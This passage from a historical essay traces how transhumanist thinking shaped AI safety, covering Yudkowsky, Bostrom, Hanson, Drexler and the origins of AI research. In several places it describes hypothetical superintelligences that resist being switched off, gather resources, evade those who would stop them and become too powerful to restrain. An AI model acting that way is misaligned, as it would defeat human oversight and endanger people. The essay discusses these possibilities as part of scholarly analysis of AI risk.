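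Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, thought the feedback was already under way. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, which produced steady exponential growth, with no obvious reason for it to turn into an explosion. Sullivan also argued that companies had long been superhuman intelligences, since a firm can build a Boeing 747 even though no single person understands the whole plane. People still use this comparison, often to suggest that societies know how to live with agents more capable than any individual. It works less well for machines that can copy themselves or think thousands of times faster than their regulators.

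The deepest disagreement was about where intelligence comes from. Hanson expected AI to need many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to gather, and he thought Yudkowsky was betting on a few big ones. If a few big insights were enough, one project might find the missing ones and leave everybody else behind, whereas a project that needed many small ones would depend on discoveries made elsewhere and could not get far ahead. When they returned to the subject in 2008, Yudkowsky still expected one AI to pull away from the rest of the world in weeks or hours, as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts. So far progress has looked more like Hanson's picture, with several companies making many improvements and buying a lot of computing power. But they disagreed mainly about what happens once machines do most of the research, and that is only starting to become testable.

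Vinge sorted the possibilities into a "hard takeoff", a "soft takeoff" and no singularity, and safety researchers still use the first two terms. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from networks of many small processes. The next most likely, he thought, was that people would never learn to manage complicated software and there would be no singularity. Hanson gave up at this point, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

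Another of Finney's posts came closer to the reasoning of later safety research. Other Extropians had compared people trying to understand posthumans to insects trying to understand people. Finney replied that insects don't do so badly. A butterfly knows nothing about human minds, but it avoids large animals, which is often the right thing to do around a human. People might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own, perhaps from general principles of selection. Safety researchers argue in a similar way that a very capable machine would seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever its final aim.

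None of the fifteen posts proposes a way to give such a machine safe aims, the problem that Good had singled out in 1959.

### Copying a mind

In the magazine's second issue, More reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). The book's best-known passage describes uploading as surgery on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the top layer of tissue and record the signals passing through it, and the surgeon writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient can't tell them apart, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer down. At the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. There is no obvious moment when the patient dies, which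 fits Moravec's view that a person is a pattern and not a particular piece of matter. *Pattern Identity*, an essay critical of uploading, takes its title from that view.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people could copy a human brain into a computer before they could write an intelligent program. This might happen because copying a brain doesn't require understanding thought. Similarly, a programmer can run old software on a new computer by imitating the old machine's circuits, without knowing how the software works.

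An upload can make another upload for the price of the hardware. As long as a worker earns more than that hardware costs to run, making more workers is profitable, so their numbers rise and wages fall towards the running cost. If an upload and all its copies copied themselves every month, the first would have more than eight billion descendants in under three years, given enough computers. Uploads who were glad to exist on such wages would make the most copies, and their attitudes would spread. Hanson expected Darwinian selection to become a powerful influence on human values again. He was not gloomy about this, because total wealth would rise, and he enjoyed the details. *Pattern Identity* quotes a passage describing uploads seven millimetres tall who think 260 times as fast as people and glow "like Tinkerbell".

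Hanson's argument matters to AI safety because it describes how things could go wrong without an accident. The uploads start with human values, but competition changes those values. Aligning each machine with its designers' wishes would not by itself prevent that.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom treated uploading as an engineering project in a long report called *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. It breaks the slicing, imaging and modelling of a brain into three stages:

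1. **Scanning.** The images have to be fine enough to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, which calls for electron microscopes. Slicing the brain destroys it.
2. **Translation.** Software follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice and finds the synapses. From their appearance it estimates what kind of cell each neuron is and how strongly it affects its neighbours. These estimates become the settings of a mathematical model.
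3. **Simulation.** The running model also needs a real or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

Nobody knows how much biological detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations per second if it's enough to record when each neuron fires, about 10^22 if the model must include the electrical behaviour of each cell's parts, and about 10^25 if it must also include the cell's chemistry. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^18 in 2022, so if the simplest kind of model is good enough, computing power is no longer the main obstacle.

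Scanning and translation are much further behind, and no one has uploaded a person. In 2024 a large team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, about 140,000 neurons. A simulation built from that map, using very simple neurons, correctly predicted which cells trigger feeding and grooming. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with roughly half a billion synapses. A human brain is more than a million times that volume. Wiring alone may also not be enough to reproduce what a brain does. Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, since 1986 and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

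Some former Extropians still hope that brain uploading will come soon. In June 2025, John Clark, who had argued with Hanson in the 1998 debate, cited a forecast under the heading *Brain uploading by October 2028?* He thought the forecast might be off by many months but not by many years.

So uploads did not come first. Yudkowsky predicted this in *Interesting Pieces of the Future* (1999), where he put uploading at about 2040 and considered it ten times harder than writing a mind from scratch. Moravec, in *The Age of Robots*, likewise called the direct imitation of nervous systems very slow and expected robotics to succeed sooner. Both were right about uploading, but companies ended up building AI by training large networks on human writing, rather than through robotics or by writing a mind by hand. Uploading now serves mainly as a thought experiment about minds that can be copied. *Most important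 century*, a series on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses it to show how duplicated minds could cause an explosion in productivity.

### Nanotechnology before AI

Drexler gave the Extropians an example of how to want a technology and fear it at the same time. In 1981 he proposed redesigning proteins to hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* explains that these protein machines would help build better ones, and that after several generations engineers could build devices to atomic specifications. The historian McCray (2012) connects molecular manufacturing with earlier plans for space colonies, and sees both as continuing an older enthusiasm for industry and mechanical progress. Both belonged to the culture of engineers who wanted to rearrange matter, which was fairly removed from computer science.

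In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers" that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. They would make goods almost free, repair diseased cells and perhaps revive the frozen dead. That last possibility explains why *Cryonics* magazine (1998) ran an interview with him in the same issue as an introduction to uploading. But a machine that copies itself from common materials might keep going until it had consumed every living thing, a danger known as the grey goo problem. Drexler also worried that the first government to have assemblers could dominate the rest.

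Eric Drexler argued against giving up nanotechnology, because if responsible researchers stopped, less responsible ones would carry on. He thought it safer for careful researchers to get there first, experiment in sealed laboratories and build defences before anybody needed them. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to help society prepare for molecular assemblers, which nobody was yet close to building.

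Much early writing on AI safety has the same structure: an enormous benefit, a disaster that allows no second attempt, a race, and an institute that starts work before the machine exists. Similarity alone would prove little, but some of the texts also refer directly to earlier work on nanotechnology or to its dangers. Yudkowsky cited Drexler as his authority for how fast a superintelligence could act. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among sudden catastrophes and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. On this evidence, transhumanists developed their thinking about dangerous but desirable technology with nanotechnology in mind, then applied much of it to AI.

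That history is awkward for AI safety, because assemblers have never been built. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued from 2001 that they never could be, since mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. Whoever was right about the chemistry, Drexler's dates were badly wrong. In a 1993 forecast recorded by Elon University, he said that by around 2015 a pocket could hold the power of a million 1993 supercomputers, but a good phone in 2015 could match perhaps a dozen.

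In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians gave dates for achievements such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Thirty years later Drexler's answers looked the worst of the seven. He had expected working assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial share of the economy beyond Earth by now. Defenders say he was out by only a factor of two if these things happen within sixty years instead of thirty, but that defence would fit almost any failed forecast whose deadline can still move. A better point in his favour is that *Engines of Creation* predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, when hardly anyone else expected one.

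The record is a good reason to distrust the dates Extropians predicted, but a weaker reason to dismiss their worries about AI. Smalley and Drexler were arguing about a machine that nobody had built or could test, whereas researchers can now test how capable AI systems behave.

### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom writes that they wanted it to serve transhumanists of every political persuasion, to be academically respectable, and to avoid the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The sociologist James Hughes, who later became the association's executive director, was a social democrat who wanted governments to make enhancement safe and available to everyone.

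This split was amicable, and More, Natasha Vita-More and Sandberg all helped to draft the association's Transhumanist Declaration. The declaration says that it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through needless prohibitions, but also tragic if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. Drexler's pairing of hope and fear had become the movement's common position. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and two years later the association renamed itself Humanity+.

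Taillandier argues that the transhumanists never shared a single picture of the future. She distinguishes three versions, the Promethean, the spontaneous and the scalar, each with a different idea, drawn from post-war liberalism, of who makes history. In the Promethean version, individuals make history by using technology to remake themselves without limit, as More hoped to do. The spontaneous version relies on markets, which use knowledge that no planner could collect. Hanson's uploads, which compete until wages fall to the cost of hardware, seem to belong here. In the scalar version, the best future is the one that most serves everyone's interests, added up over the very long term.

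In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier divides transhumanists by their politics. The libertarians imagined revolutionary change, and the liberals gradual improvement through the ethical use of enhancement. She calls a third outlook conservative because it aims to reduce existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive. The label captures a real change, though it is an odd one for people who may hope to fill the galaxy with digital minds. Someone who adds up the interests of everyone who might ever live has a strong reason to be cautious, since extinction would prevent all of those future lives, while delaying technology by a few decades would sacrifice comparatively little. More's ideal of self-transformation supplies no such reason, and a person who hopes to escape death through technology may die during the delay.

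The disagreement has outlasted the list. In January 2026 Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reported on a debate about AI among More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky still regarded advanced AI as a major existential risk, while other participants stressed the existential risk of not building it.

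## How did a project to hasten superintelligence turn into one to make it safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky started out wanting to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that when he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, he knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. In July 2000, after conversations at a Foresight Institute gathering that spring, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to do so. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns for an international halt to building superintelligence. It changed direction in stages, and Yudkowsky wrote at length about most of them.

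### The case for hurrying

When some people asked the young Yudkowsky how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought they were refusing to admit how much intelligence matters. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee, so he felt sure that a superintelligence would be supermoral as well.

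By 1997 he had an argument that seemed to make the question unnecessary. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. That possibility adds nothing to any option, so it drops out of the calculation.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
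4. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so finding it will take a superintelligence.
5. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence might kill everybody must think either that killing everybody is right or that nothing is right. In the first case it should go ahead, and in the second the objection has no force.

The arithmetic in the second step is correct, since adding zero to every option doesn't change which one is best. The fifth step overlooks the possibility that killing everybody is wrong and the superintelligence does it anyway. Yudkowsky missed this because he took "right" to mean whatever would compel any mind that understood it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he identifies that assumption as the flaw.

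He also had more ordinary reasons for haste. A superintelligence might save many lives, and he feared somebody would build nanotechnological weapons first. In 2000 he started his own mailing list, SL4, for people who shared his interest in the singularity. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future someone could consider calmly. Uploading and nanotechnology, favourite subjects of the Extropians, were at level three.

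### Friendly AI

Within a year of founding the institute, Yudkowsky was writing about how to make a superintelligence benevolent. In the spring of 2001 he posted a draft (Yudkowsky, 2001) to the Extropians' list for comment, and in May Ray Kurzweil's website published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001). The first readers of this early work on alignment were therefore mostly transhumanists, and Eric Drexler endorsed it.

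The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was nearly the length of a book. It defines a Friendly AI as one that helps people and does not harm them, however far it advances beyond them. This rules out any safeguard that depends on the machine being stupid or misinformed, because the safeguard would fail as the machine improved. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume nobody could restrain a superintelligence by force. The designers had to give it good aims, since "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

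He was still optimistic in other respects. He expected the work on Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. He thought that a Friendly AI, after it took off, would probably become the operating system of the solar system and offer each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system's matter and a chance to upload. Anyone who preferred to stay biological could remain on Earth.

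Yudkowsky wanted only one such system because he thought that many would be unstable. If people kept launching independent superintelligences, an aggressive one would eventually appear. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among a hundred would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The reasoning is sound if the systems are independent and the defenders can't stop an attacker, but the remedy puts every human being under a single machine. He replied that a Friendly AI would abandon the scheme if it turned out to be harmful, but this helps only if the designers have succeeded in making the AI Friendly.

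So in 2001 he had taken up safety but still wanted to hasten superintelligence. According to passages that Gleiberman (2023) quotes in *Effective Altruism*, a hostile history of the movement, the institute was still promoting the singularity to donors the following year as a way to cure cancer and end hunger and poverty. It asked them whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else.

The sharper break came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains that he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw how badly they would have gone. He also saw that he had avoided changing his plans for six years. He concluded that he was not ready to build a superintelligence and did not yet know how, and that a good excuse for hurrying, such as the lives at stake, would not affect whether the machine killed everyone.

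### Why intelligence does not bring good goals

Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the argument that changed Yudkowsky's mind. To act intelligently, a machine has to predict the outcome of each possible action and choose the action whose outcome it ranks highest. Greater intelligence improves the predictions but need not change the ranking. An engineer could reverse the ranking without making any prediction less accurate. Even a superintelligence that understood perfectly what people mean by "wrong" might use that understanding only to work out who would try to stop it.

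Replying to Yudkowsky's case for alarm, the economist Caplan (2016) was unsure about the jargon in Yudkowsky's summary of the thesis but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Philosophers who follow Kant and believe that a fully rational being must also be moral would disagree. They have to explain what mistake an immoral machine is making, since it need not be wrong about any ordinary fact.

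A more practical objection is that the thesis shows only that intelligence without good values is possible. Companies now train a model's abilities and much of its character on the same human writing, so good values might usually accompany intelligence even though nothing guarantees it. But that would be a result of the training, and someone would have to check it. The thesis was enough to refute the young Yudkowsky, who had relied on intelligence guaranteeing good values.

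Nothing in this argument comes from transhumanism. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot supply a person's aims, and I. J. Good had seen in 1959 that machines would have to get their aims from people. Yudkowsky's ambition to build a superintelligence came from his transhumanism, but he began to worry about it because he gave up a belief that had made building one look safe.

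### What should the machine want?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divides the problem of Friendly AI into three tasks: keeping a machine's goal fixed while the machine rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and finding a way to specify goals that doesn't wipe out humanity. He calls the last the hard part. For instance, programmers who train an AI to make people smile might get one that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

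Yudkowsky's proposal for what the machine should do starts with an example. A man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without getting him what he wants. Yudkowsky suggests treating all of humanity the same way. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed together. It should then act where those wishes agree.

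Agreement here is weighted, so a strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need much wider agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to rule one out. If people's wishes were too scattered, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down.

The plan no longer promises anyone an upload or a share of the solar system. If people would choose, on reflection, to remain as they are, the AI should let them. The plan is still partly transhumanist, because the AI defers to improved versions of people, who know more and think faster than anyone alive. Someone who doubts that a cleverer self would be a better judge of how to live has little reason to accept that self's verdict.

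Yudkowsky still intended to build a superintelligence, before anyone else built a dangerous one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought this was unrealistic. Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, he predicted that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky answered that designers could not add Friendliness as a module, because the whole AI had to be built around doing the right thing. He also thought researchers would never see what the problem required while they were watching their rivals. Legg has been right about the order so far, since companies are building ever more capable systems without a general solution to alignment, though Yudkowsky would reply that a group gains nothing by being first if its machine kills it.

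### Relinquish or steer?

In 2000, the year the institute began, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed the simpler policy of giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Beard and Torres 2024, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*). His article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* that April, warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could make human beings an endangered species. These technologies can copy themselves, and small groups might be able to misuse them without rare materials or large factories. Joy had learned much of what frightened him from transhumanists. He dated his alarm to a 1998 meeting with Kurzweil, and had also read Moravec and Drexler.

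Yudkowsky objected to the word "we" in Joy's article. Humanity was not united enough to relinquish anything, he wrote, and if it were, it could end world hunger. He suggested that Joy's supporters first try to abolish nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. Meanwhile, he argued, computers would keep improving until a lone hacker could build an AI. More computing power would make it easier to build an AI but not to make one Friendly, so delay would favour careless developers. He also opposed regulation, because he expected legislators to require crude rules that sounded safe.

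Yudkowsky preferred what he called selective support, which meant choosing the technology that ought to come first and speeding it up. He chose Friendly AI because it could help people manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe. Bostrom called a similar policy "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It builds on Drexler's earlier advice that responsible people should get to assemblers first.

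Yudkowsky used hypothetical numbers to compare relinquishment with a policy that carries a steady 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. In his example, an attempt at relinquishment has a 5 per cent chance of removing all danger, and a 95 per cent chance of failing and leaving a 90 per cent risk. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent, so the other policy is much better. But relinquishment would be the safer choice if it had more than a 78 per cent chance of working.

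Relinquishment, as Joy proposed it, has become more feasible in one respect. The most advanced models need enormous data centres and specialised chips that very few companies can make, so their builders are easier to watch than hackers in basements. Yudkowsky has also changed his mind. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book calling for a worldwide halt, and in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's companion site, he calls his younger self an "accelerationist". He still hopes that people will eventually create superintelligence, but for now he supports something close to relinquishment.

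### What Bostrom meant by existential risk

Bostrom's paper on existential risks came out in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Readers of its definition often treat the part about lost potential as a technicality beside extinction, but the paper's four kinds of catastrophe, which Beard and Torres set out, show how much it covers:

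- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arises, but only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses almost everything of value.

Bostrom uses posthumanity to define three of his four kinds of existential risk. Someone who doesn't want posthumans could accept a comfortable "crunch", in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, and still agree that every "bang", or sudden extinction, would be a catastrophe. Bostrom's list of bangs includes a "badly programmed superintelligence". Yudkowsky and Bostrom were already reading each other's work. *Creating Friendly AI* quotes the definition of existential risk from an early version of Bostrom's paper,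 and Beard and Torres think Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem echoes Yudkowsky.

### Astronomical waste

A year later, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom asked what a utilitarian should think about delay. He estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, if humanity settled it. He assumed about 10^13 stars with room for 10^10 biological people around each, which gives 10^23 people at a time.

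Computers could hold many more. Bostrom supposed that a civilisation using all of a star's energy might perform 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. That gives 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 in the supercluster. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. Dividing by the three billion or so seconds in a century gives roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per second. Bostrom's figure is 10^29, but the inputs are so rough that the difference hardly matters.

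This sounds like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose that the settled future would last T years and produce value v per year, and that humanity has a probability p of reaching it. Its expected value is p × v × T. Now suppose that a delay of d years raises the probability by one percentage point. The expected value becomes (p + 0.01) × v × (T − d). The two are equal when

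d = 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future could last a billion years, the delay worth accepting is about 10 million years when survival is otherwise nearly certain, and nearly 20 million when the odds of survival are even. The calculation counts both faster progress and greater safety, but safety outweighs speed because the future he imagines is so long. The two goals are therefore compatible, though Gleiberman finds it incongruous that Bostrom values both.

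The value per year, v, has dropped out of the result. It therefore makes no difference to this comparison whether the future contains 10^38 digital minds or a few billion farmers. The digital lives matter when someone compares reducing existential risk with another cause, such as preventing malaria, because then the size of the future counts. The choice between speed and safety depends on how long the future lasts:

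| Length of the future | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | About 10 million years |
| 10 million years | About 100,000 years |
| 10,000 years | About 100 years |
| 100 years | About 1 year |

*Assuming that survival is otherwise almost certain.*

Space settlement helps to justify the top row, since a species spread over many stars might outlast any one disaster. A message in a 2005 thread on the Extropians' list, *The Proactionary Principle*, compares humanity to a person who doesn't age but can still have accidents. However careful that person is, an accident will eventually kill them unless the danger passes. If humanity ran a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to last about 10,000 years, and Bostrom's millions of years would shrink to about a hundred. His figure therefore depends on a short dangerous period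 followed by a very safe one. Torres has argued that settling space could lead to catastrophe, in which case the safe period might never come.

The case for putting safety before speed depends most on total utilitarianism, the view that creating an additional happy person is good in the same way as benefiting an existing one. Many philosophers reject this view, including Jan Narveson, who was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Someone who rejects it might count only the eight billion people now alive, in which case one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so if a superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify only sixteen months of delay. Bostrom recognised that utilitarians who care only about existing people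 have to balance safety against speed.

A reader can therefore drop total utilitarianism, digital minds and space settlement and still have an excellent reason to fear extinction, because 80 million deaths would be a terrible loss. Whether such a reader should favour a long delay depends on what AI would bring. Someone who expects it to abolish death loses much more by waiting than someone who expects better medicines and cheaper software, so people with the least transhumanist hopes may have the strongest reason to slow down.

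### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

In 2005 Bostrom became the first director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied these questions until the university closed it in 2024. Its staff worked on human enhancement and mind uploading as well as on catastrophes. The Singularity Institute had meanwhile recruited Bostrom as an adviser, and from 2006 it held the Singularity Summits, where technologists and investors heard about the dangers of AI along with its promise.

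Yudkowsky was also trying to improve how people reasoned. If humanity gets only one chance with superintelligence, researchers can't learn by trial and error, so they have to avoid mistakes in advance. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote almost daily about probability, bias and morality on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson. Those essays, which include accounts of his own errors, became the founding texts of LessWrong in 2009. Many readers who came for the advice on clear thinking became interested in the arguments about AI and kept reading.

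The institute sold the summit and the Singularity name to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found, and renamed itself MIRI in January 2013. By then its researchers were mainly working on mathematical questions about how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. They were no longer trying to build a superintelligence themselves in the near future, but they still wanted one to exist.

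Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to people who had never heard of the Extropians. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to stop, that it could have almost any final goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself. He discusses Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as one way to choose a better goal. He also estimates, in a separate box, how many digital lives the universe could hold, but his case for the danger does not depend on this estimate.

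Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that in the book Bostrom also adopted Yudkowsky's 2001 division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones, which made the danger look like a technical problem when it was also a political one. Pueyo imagines an economy of barely regulated firms in which engineers have solved alignment and every AI does as it is told. The firms that keep the most earnings grow fastest, so competition favours those that pay the least in wages, dividends and taxes. With machines to replace workers, managers and eventually investors, all three payments could fall towards zero, and even the rich would lose their place in the economy.

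The criticism fits *Creating Friendly AI*, which opposed regulation and hoped the cleverest programmers would win. It is less fair to transhumanists in general. Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads described similar competition, and Bostrom's book also discusses such futures.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres place these events in a longer history of research on existential risk. Before 2002, they write, most of the thinking about such risks came from novelists and worried scientists. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and Carl Sagan and others warned in the 1980s that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a worldwide famine. Beard and Torres then distinguish three overlapping waves of research, with some people belonging to more than one.

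| Wave | What it kept | What it dropped | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist, from 2002 | The scientists' habit of tracing each disaster from a single cause | Their focus on death and collapse | Lost posthuman potential as a kind of catastrophe |
| Effective altruist, after 2009 | The enormous value of the long-term future | Any required belief in transhumanism | Expected-value calculations, comparison of causes, much more money |
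| Systems-based, from the mid-2010s | The study of extinction and collapse | The duty to maximise future value | Work on why societies are vulnerable, with a wider range of ethical views |

In 2015 the effective altruists Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed redefining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. The new definition doesn't mention posthumans or technology, so people can apply it to whatever they think valuable. Effective altruists also had a different reason for choosing AI, one that didn't require any opinion about uploading. They looked for problems that were important, neglected and solvable, and many put AI ahead of climate change because so few people were working on it.

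Researchers in the third wave went further and questioned the focus on spectacular technological disasters. Karin Kuhlemann called these "sexy" risks and contrasted them with slow, messy ones such as soil erosion and the loss of fresh water. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge proposed asking which vital systems a threat could break, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent it. This approach led to more work on AI misuse and on how powerful AI systems interact with society.

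The scheme is helpful, but its authors are not neutral. Torres is a leading critic of the first two waves, and both authors have worked in the kind of research they describe as the third. They also date the Singularity Institute to 2005, five years too late, which hides that it set out to build a superintelligence before Bostrom had published his definition. They acknowledge that the philosopher John Leslie had already surveyed the threats to human survival in *The End of the World* (1996). Leslie was not writing as a transhumanist, and he discussed dangerous machines as well as nuclear war and disease. Scholars could have built an academic field on his book, but those who built one mostly started from Bostrom's paper and adopted its definition.

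## Did AI research and the AGI companies grow out of transhumanism?

AI research did not grow out of transhumanism. Its founders were mathematicians and engineers who drew on the theory of computation, the study of nerve cells and wartime electronics, and none of the field's main methods is known to come from transhumanist writing. Transhumanists had more influence on the companies that set out to build AGI. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through Eliezer Yudkowsky, and OpenAI's two best-known founders publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they started the company. It is harder to say how much this sped up AI, because in the same years researchers discovered that large neural networks work, which would have attracted money anyway.

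### The Dartmouth proposal

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The plan rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it".

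The four proposers briefly described their backgrounds. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs had developed the statistical theory of information. Nathaniel Rochester had worked on radar for seven years before he helped design IBM's 701 computer. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells, and John McCarthy studied Turing machines and the mathematics of thought. The earlier work they mention is mostly by people with similar backgrounds. Julian Huxley had been using the word "transhumanism" for four years by then, but his ideas about it were no help in programming a computer.

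McCarthy took his idea for the Dartmouth workshop to the Rockefeller Foundation. According to Wikipedia's article *Dartmouth workshop*, the foundation's director of biological and medical research wasn't sure the foundation would fund such a visionary project. The rivalries that shaped the new field were academic. McCarthy, for example, wanted to keep his distance from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, so that he wouldn't have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

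One of the proposal's seven topics is self-improvement. McCarthy and colleagues thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and that researchers could study the question abstractly. They wrote this four years before I. J. Good wrote about an explosion, so AI researchers were interested from the start in an idea that many people now associate with the Extropians. But the passage is only a few lines long, and it doesn't suggest that the improvement might speed up or become dangerous.

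### Neural networks and public money

Neural networks, the method behind today's models, are older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described a nerve cell as a unit that adds up its incoming signals and fires if the total is high enough. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used US Navy funding to build a network of such units that learned from its mistakes by changing the strength of its connections.

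Much of the rest came from statistics. A statistician who fits a line to data chooses the slope and height that make the errors as small as possible. Training a neural network is the same kind of task, except that a large network has billions of settings instead of two. Backpropagation works out how much each setting contributed to the error, so that a program can adjust all of them at once. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it well known in 1986.

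Hinton was interested in how brains work. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed him for a 1984 article, recalls in Fortune (2026) that Hinton expected little from formal symbol manipulation, which most AI researchers then favoured, and much more from patterns of activity across many connected units working at once. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics with John Hopfield for this work, as GZERO Media (2024) reported. Hopfield had borrowed his mathematics from the physics of magnets.

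Governments funded this research for most of this time. The Pentagon's research agency financed the leading American laboratories from the 1960s, hoping for machines that could understand speech or drive themselves. Canada funded Hinton's work on neural networks when few people expected much from it. A historian could write a full account of these methods without mentioning Ettinger, FM-2030 or the Extropians.

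### Minsky and Moravec

Some AI researchers were nevertheless transhumanists. Minsky wrote the foreword to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, supervised Drexler's doctorate and advised the cryonics firm Alcor. In 1994 he wrote in *Scientific American* that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. He hoped that people would eventually replace their brains with something faster and longer lasting.

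Those writings are good evidence of what Minsky wanted but poor evidence of where his technical work came from, since most of it came decades earlier. His learning machine dates from 1951. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that the simplest neural networks cannot learn some easy distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many researchers blame the book for driving talent and money away from neural networks for over a decade. So if Minsky's influence counts as transhumanist, some transhumanist influence held back the method that eventually succeeded.

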